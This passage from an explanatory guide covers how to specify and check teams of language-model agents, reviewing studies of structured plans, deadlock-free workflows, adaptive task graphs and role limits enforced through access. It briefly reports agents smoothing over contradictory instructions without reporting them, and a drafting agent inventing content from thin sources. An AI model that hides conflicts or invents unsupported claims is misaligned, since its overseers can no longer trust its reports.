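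Checking every pair of clauses in a 40-clause description takes 780 comparisons, but adding one clause to 39 that the author has already checked takes only 39. Sorting the clauses by the action they govern, such as editing, commenting or approving, reduces the work further. If 40 clauses fall into eight groups of five, only 80 pairs share a group. A clause that concerns two actions belongs in both groups. Mason used a similar filter on Claude Code's instructions to reduce about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200.

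For each pair, the author should try to describe a situation in which both clauses apply but can't both be followed. For revisions 2 and 4, that situation is "the chemist reports an error after approval". If the author can't think of such a situation, the clauses are probably compatible.

Checking rules in pairs doesn't reveal every problem. Suppose the scientist approves a draft only after the chemist has commented, the chemist comments only on a draft marked final, and the patent agent marks a draft final only after the scientist has approved it. The team can finish under any two of these rules, but under all three nobody can take the first step. Tracing a complete run on paper catches this kind of circular dependency.

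**Using a separate checker.** Mason argues that a model carrying out contradictory instructions can't be relied on to detect the contradictions, because it smooths them over to get on with the work. The low reporting rate in Laddha and colleagues' experiment supports this, but Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, so it isn't true of every agent and every conflict. Giving a separate model only the text and the task of finding contradictions is cheap. Mason's open-ended reading of all three vendors' instructions cost 27 cents.

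Such a checker raises many false alarms. Human reviewers confirmed 57% of the conflicts flagged in dos Santos and colleagues' study and only 7% of those in Tafreshipour and colleagues' earlier one. False alarms should be easier to dismiss if the checker must describe the situation in which two clauses clash. The description's author should make the final judgement, since an apparent contradiction may be a deliberate exception.

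**Rerunning earlier cases.** The author should save the job behind each bad run, along with the fact that was wrong, and rerun all of these jobs after every revision. A new sentence about approval could easily bring back the untested compounds. Few developers seem prepared to do this. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked for projects where they could compare a prompt's results before and after a documented change, and only 7 of 101 had suitable tests or sample inputs.

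Every clash the author repairs should become a case too, because ordinary runs may not trigger it. If the chemist reports an error after approval in one run out of 20, there is a 60% chance that this won't happen in any of ten ordinary runs. The author can create the situation by sending the chemist a corrected laboratory record just after the scientist approves the application.

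## Moving from free text to a structured plan or protocol

A long description is laborious to check partly because it is prose. A rule about approval can appear anywhere, and nothing shows when it has been left out. A structured plan has a fixed place for each kind of decision, so the author can see when a decision is missing.

Pan and colleagues built their design tool, AgentCoord, after interviews with four experts showed how messy descriptions become when people patch them. To find out what a plan should contain, they and the experts surveyed 25 papers and seven open-source projects on teams of agents.

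### How AgentCoord structures a plan

The plan outline lists tasks that the team carries out in order. Each task takes in certain key objects, which are important intermediate products such as a list of older patents, and produces a new one. Each task also has a group of agents and a sequence of actions.

The user states a goal and supplies a pool of candidate agents. A language model then fills in the plan in three stages:

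1. **Plan outline.** The model divides the goal into tasks and gives each a name, a description, its inputs and its output.
2. **Agent assignment.** For each task, the model reads the candidates' profiles and chooses a group.
3. **Task process.** For each task, the model writes the actions in order.

An action consists of an agent's name, a plain-language instruction, the relevant earlier results, and one of four types. The types are "propose" (contribute something to the task), "critique" (give feedback on another agent's result), "improve" (revise an earlier result), and "finalize" (deliver the result of the task). Pan and colleagues note that the name and the instruction would be enough to run an action. The other two fields clarify how the actions relate to each other.

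The user can edit the plan or request alternatives before running it. In one example, the user asks for a version in which "Isabella takes the lead in writing novel while Carlos helps review". This request is as vague as any team description, but the model turns it into a list of actions that the user can read and correct.

For the patent team, the outline could contain a search for older patents and then the drafting of the application. The drafting task might look like this:

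| | Agent | Type | Instruction | Important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patent agent | Propose | Draft the complete application | Disclosure, older patents |
| 2 | Chemist | Critique | List the claims that the test data do not support | Action 1, laboratory records |
| 3 | Clinical research scientist | Critique | List the statements about treatment that lack evidence | Action 1 |
| 4 | Patent agent | Improve | Revise the draft in the light of both critiques | Actions 1, 2 and 3 |
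| 5 | Clinical research scientist | Finalize | Deliver the application | Action 4 |

The table specifies who drafts and who finalizes, and it limits the advisers to one comment each, in turn. If finalizing means having the final say, only three of the 192 procedures in the formal model fit the table, and they differ only in the merging rule.

If the chemist wants to drop a compound from a claim and the scientist wants to keep it, the instruction "Revise the draft in the light of both critiques" does not specify what the patent agent should do. AgentCoord has no field for a merging rule or a conflict rule, so the author has to write one in ordinary prose in the instruction for action 4. The wording of an instruction also determines whether the scientist may refuse to deliver a bad application. The plan can't represent a rule such as "return the draft at most twice", because its actions form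 a fixed sequence without conditions.

The sentence "The patent agent drafts the whole application, and the clinical research scientist has the final say" settles as much about drafting and approval as the table does, so good prose can be as precise as a structured plan. The plan's advantage is that an author who never thought about approval will see the model's guess in the last row and can change it before the run.

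### The test with 12 participants

Pan and colleagues compared AgentCoord with AutoGen's group chat and with a version of AutoAgents to which they had added a text editor. All three systems ran on GPT-4. Twelve participants used each system to design a team for a goal of their choice, such as writing a tutorial on bubble sort for children. They then ran the team and improved the plan.

Participants gave AgentCoord's structure an average of 4.75 out of 5, both for being expressive and easy to understand and for helping with the design. They rated the model's initial plan 4.50 as a starting point. They also rated AgentCoord above both alternatives for understanding the plan, exploring other options, analysing the result and satisfaction with that result.

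The accounts of what went wrong are more informative than the ratings. AutoGen did not require a format for its plans. Its runs often strayed from what users expected and sometimes looped endlessly. AutoAgents required a list of steps with named agents, and its runs never looped, but its results usually lacked something the plan had called for. In one story, for example, the main characters chosen in an earlier step did not appear. AgentCoord had the same problem, although its users could usually trace the cause and correct that part of the plan.

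A list of steps prevented endless loops but did not make the agents carry out every step properly. A limit on the number of turns would also have stopped the loops, but it would not have kept the agents from straying.

The test is limited because its ratings are opinions collected by the people who built the tool. The paper reports no independent score for the results and no count of loops or omissions. AgentCoord also had a graphical display, while the other two systems printed their results in a text terminal, so participants may have preferred it for the display rather than the structure. All 12 participants were aged 23 to 28 and came from the local university. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and probably lose track of a plan less often.

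### Giving every loop an owner

AgentCoord can't express loops, which many teams need. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) adapts an established notation for communication protocols. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. In the paper's language, the user writes one workflow for the whole team, using messages, actions by single agents, choices and loops. Every choice and loop has exactly one owner, the agent that decides which way to go. Software then derives a separate program for each agent.

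In their main example, two models called LLM1 and LLM2 consider whether a diagnosis such as sepsis fits a patient's notes:

1. Both models receive the notes and assess them independently.
2. LLM2 sends its verdict to LLM1, which runs a simple function to check whether the two verdicts agree.
3. While they disagree and rounds remain, the models exchange verdicts and reasons, both reconsider, and LLM1 compares the new verdicts.
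4. LLM1 sends the user the agreed verdict, or "unknown" if they never agreed.

LLM1 controls the loop. The software makes it tell LLM2 in each round whether to continue, because otherwise LLM2 could wait for another round after LLM1 had left the loop. The example also includes a merging rule (both must agree), a limit on the number of rounds, and a result to use if they fail to agree.

Bollig and colleagues proved that every valid workflow is free of deadlock, and checked the proof by computer. Deadlock here means that agents wait for messages that can never arrive, not that they have a disagreement nobody can settle. The circular rules described earlier would deadlock the patent team, because approval, comments and a final draft each had to wait for another. Nobody could write those rules as a workflow, because a workflow has to put one of the steps first.

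Deadlock freedom means that any partly finished run can still be extended to a complete one. It doesn't mean that every run will finish. The protocol's author sets the limit on rounds, and a call to a model may never return. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover a rule like "the chemist takes over if the scientist has not answered after ten minutes".

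The guarantee also doesn't cover the quality of the models' or the workflow author's judgement. If both models wrongly agree on sepsis, the workflow returns the wrong diagnosis without any technical fault. If the author replaced the last function with one that always returns LLM1's verdict, the merging rule would be worse, but the workflow would still be free of deadlock.

A small experiment by Bollig and colleagues shows that a workflow can be valid but wrong. Six models had to write workflows in which three calculator agents evaluated an arithmetic expression. If the expression contained a division by zero, the whole result was supposed to be 0. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run. The software rejected everything written by the three weakest models. It accepted 28 workflows from the other three, and all 28 finished, but only 22 gave the right answer. The other six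 treated only the division as 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, yet four of its answers were wrong. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better, but checking the message flow still can't establish what the author meant by "0".

### A plan that the agents can change

A fixed workflow suits an author who knows the steps in advance. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, tested a protocol called LATTE for work in which the steps emerge along the way. A lead agent begins by writing a graph of subtasks. Each subtask has a status, can have an owner, and lists the other subtasks that must be finished first. The agents can then change the graph, but only through seven operations:

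| Operation | Who may use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Lead or worker | Adds a subtask and the subtasks it depends on |
| Assign | Lead | Gives a waiting subtask to a worker |
| Claim | Worker | Takes a subtask that is ready to start |
| Complete | The subtask's owner | Marks it as done |
| Release | Lead | Takes a subtask back so that another worker can do it |
| Close | Lead | Marks a subtask as done without the owner's report |
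| Verify | Lead | Adds a check of a finished subtask |

If two workers claim the same subtask, the software accepts the claim it processes first. If a worker does nothing for more than four rounds, the software alerts the lead. The subtasks are still described in prose, so the protocol governs who may change the plan but not how an agent does its work.

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran 300 trials with teams of five agents that used either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The teams analysed a dataset, debugged a program or extended a software library. The researchers compared LATTE with MetaGPT (fixed job titles in a fixed order), a leader with workers, a leaderless group of peers, and a version of LATTE in which nobody could change the graph after the planning phase. The table shows averages over the trials that the paper counts as successful.

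| Team | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Peers | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Fixed graph | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

LATTE used far fewer tokens than any other team, partly because its agents overwrote each other's work much less often than the peers or the leader's workers did. Its leads over the peers in accuracy and time were not statistically significant.

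The comparison with the fixed graph is the most useful for an author because the two teams differ mainly in whether the plan can change. In debugging, where agents discover what is broken as they go, LATTE reached 100% accuracy and the fixed graph 44%. In extending the library, where the instructions listed every function in advance, both reached 40%. Being able to change the plan therefore improved accuracy only when the agents didn't know the steps beforehand, though it still saved tokens on the library task, where LATTE used 98,000 and the fixed graph 140,000.

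LATTE can reassign work, which also reduces the long waits that come with fixed assignments. The lead took a subtask back in 36% of trials. Workers finished a subtask in 39 seconds on average, compared with 76 seconds in the teams with a fixed graph.

The experiment had no single-agent baseline, which matters because teams often gain little over one agent in software work. All the tasks had natural boundaries, and Mieczkowski and colleagues warn that planning may take more effort than it saves on short tasks. The patent team could still borrow the "discover" operation. If the search finds an older patent that covers half the compound family, the patent agent could add a subtask to compare the claims with it, even though the author had not foreseen one.

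### Comparing five structures on the same task

More structure doesn't necessarily produce better results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov first list seven things that a specification of teamwork should fix:

1. the agents, with the form of their inputs and outputs
2. who may send messages to whom
3. who decides what
4. whether agents act in rounds, on receiving a message, or independently
5. how several outputs become one
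6. when the work stops
7. what happens if an agent doesn't answer, returns something unusable or keeps disagreeing

They observe that the last point usually stays implicit. Writers can also use the list to check a prose description. AgentCoord, for example, has no field for the fifth or seventh point.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov then compared five ways of coordinating agents while keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools and the prompt template the same. Each team estimated the probability of "yes" for 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to web search. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

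(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Structure | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, analyst and forecaster in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
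| Mutual critique and revision | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market's prices scored 0.152, so no team beat them. No difference between the teams was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that discussion until agreement is worse than the other structures. The cost differences are much clearer. The planner with specialists cost three times as much as averaging independent forecasts and showed no benefit.

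The researchers also predicted what kind of errors each structure would make, and count three of the five predictions as upheld "in spirit", which seems generous. They expected the planner to have a low calibration error, meaning a small gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, but it had one of the highest. They expected discussion until agreement to have a very low calibration error relative to the value on which the agents converged. They count this prediction as upheld, although discussion until agreement had the highest error when measured against actual outcomes. Someone writing a team's instructions therefore can't yet rely on its structure to predict how it will fail, and still has to run the team to find out.

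### Enforcing roles through access

A plan can assign a role, but an agent may still step outside it. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that limits what each agent can see. A Composer drafts a document from sources. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns it if a claim lacks support. A Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100, and drafts scoring below 85 go back to the Composer.

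The Critic can't open the sources because the software doesn't give it a function for retrieving them, so it needs no instruction to ignore them. Waites's reason is that a reviewer who knows the evidence may accept a claim that the text doesn't explain. The separation may not be complete, since the Critic can retrieve feedback, which includes the Corroborator's reports on how the draft compares with the sources.

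Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 writing tasks. The Corroborator rejected 52% of 733 drafts. In 98 tasks with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts. In one task, the Composer had to summarise a literature review but received only a search transcript with titles and snippets. It invented themes at first, but after several rejections it refused to make anything up and offered four alternatives, which the Critic scored at 85.

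These results don't show that the limits on access caused the improvement. Waites ran no comparison with a Critic that could see the sources, or with a single agent. The Critic assigns the quality scores, and work continues until it gives a high one, so scores would tend to rise with or without the limits. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of real quality control, but random decisions with even odds would produce the same split. Rejected claims also weren't necessarily false. Six rejected drafts described features of the system itself, some of which existed but were undocumented. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

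Restricting access is a good way to enforce a clear limit, even without evidence that it improves the writing. If the chemist has read-only access to the application, the chemist can't overwrite it. The author can then drop "Do not edit the application" from the chemist's brief, leaving one less clause that could contradict another. But the chemist also can't take over the drafting if the patent agent fails, unless somebody changes the permissions.

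### Planning in prose and in a graph

Some tools let the user switch between prose and structure. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one called AMBIPOM, which displays the plan as a graph beside a chat window. The user can ask in the chat for changes to the whole plan or to selected steps, edit the graph directly, or have a model merge or split steps.

Thirteen people from one research lab repaired faulty plans using AMBIPOM and a simpler version that offered only chat about the whole plan and basic manual edits. Participants combined the methods, typically asking for a broad change in the chat and then correcting details by hand. Manual editing gave them the most control but took the most effort. Asking the model to revise the whole plan was easy but risky, like "rolling a dice". Having a model merge or split steps was a popular compromise.

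The extra features reduced participants' mental effort, but their plans were slightly better with the simpler version. As they got tired, they also checked intermediate results less carefully and began to accept results that merely looked plausible. A graph makes a plan easier to check, but users still have to keep checking it.

He and colleagues also tested how well a model revises a plan. They damaged correct plans in known ways and told the model what to repair. For arithmetic problems, they ran the repaired plans and counted the correct answers:

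| What the model did | Correct answers, all repairs | Adding a missing step | Rewording a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Rewrote only the selected steps | 54.5% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| Rewrote the selected steps with the whole plan in view | 65.7% | 37.8% | 88.0% |

Rewriting only the selected steps left everything else unchanged, as the author of a long description would want. This worked slightly better than rewriting the whole plan when a step needed rewording, but it usually failed when a step was missing, probably because a new step has to connect with the others. The prototype used GPT-4o, so a current model may do better. After adding a step to a plan, an author should still check every step that depends on its result.

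### Which form suits which task

Prose is easy to write, and it lets agents respond to surprises, which AgentCoord's fixed plans do not allow. A structured plan is easier to check, because a missing owner is visible and software can test whether the steps fit together. It can also keep a change to one part from affecting the rest.

None of these experiments compares a structured plan with a careful prose description that settles the same points, and the free-form teams often had less guidance as well as less structure. Some of the advantage of structure may therefore come from the decisions an author must make to fill in a form. An author who works through the seven points above could get part of that advantage in prose.

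For a short, one-off task, a prose description that names a drafter and gives rules for merging and stopping is probably enough. A fixed plan makes more sense if the team will repeat a job with known steps, or if an action such as filing the application must never happen before approval. For debugging or open-ended research, a plan that agents can change through fixed operations seems better than a rigid sequence or a free discussion.

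Most teams can combine these forms. For the patent team, the table of five actions could set the order of work, and file permissions could stop the advisers from editing the application. The instruction for action 4 would still need a prose rule that the laboratory records settle contradictions between critiques.
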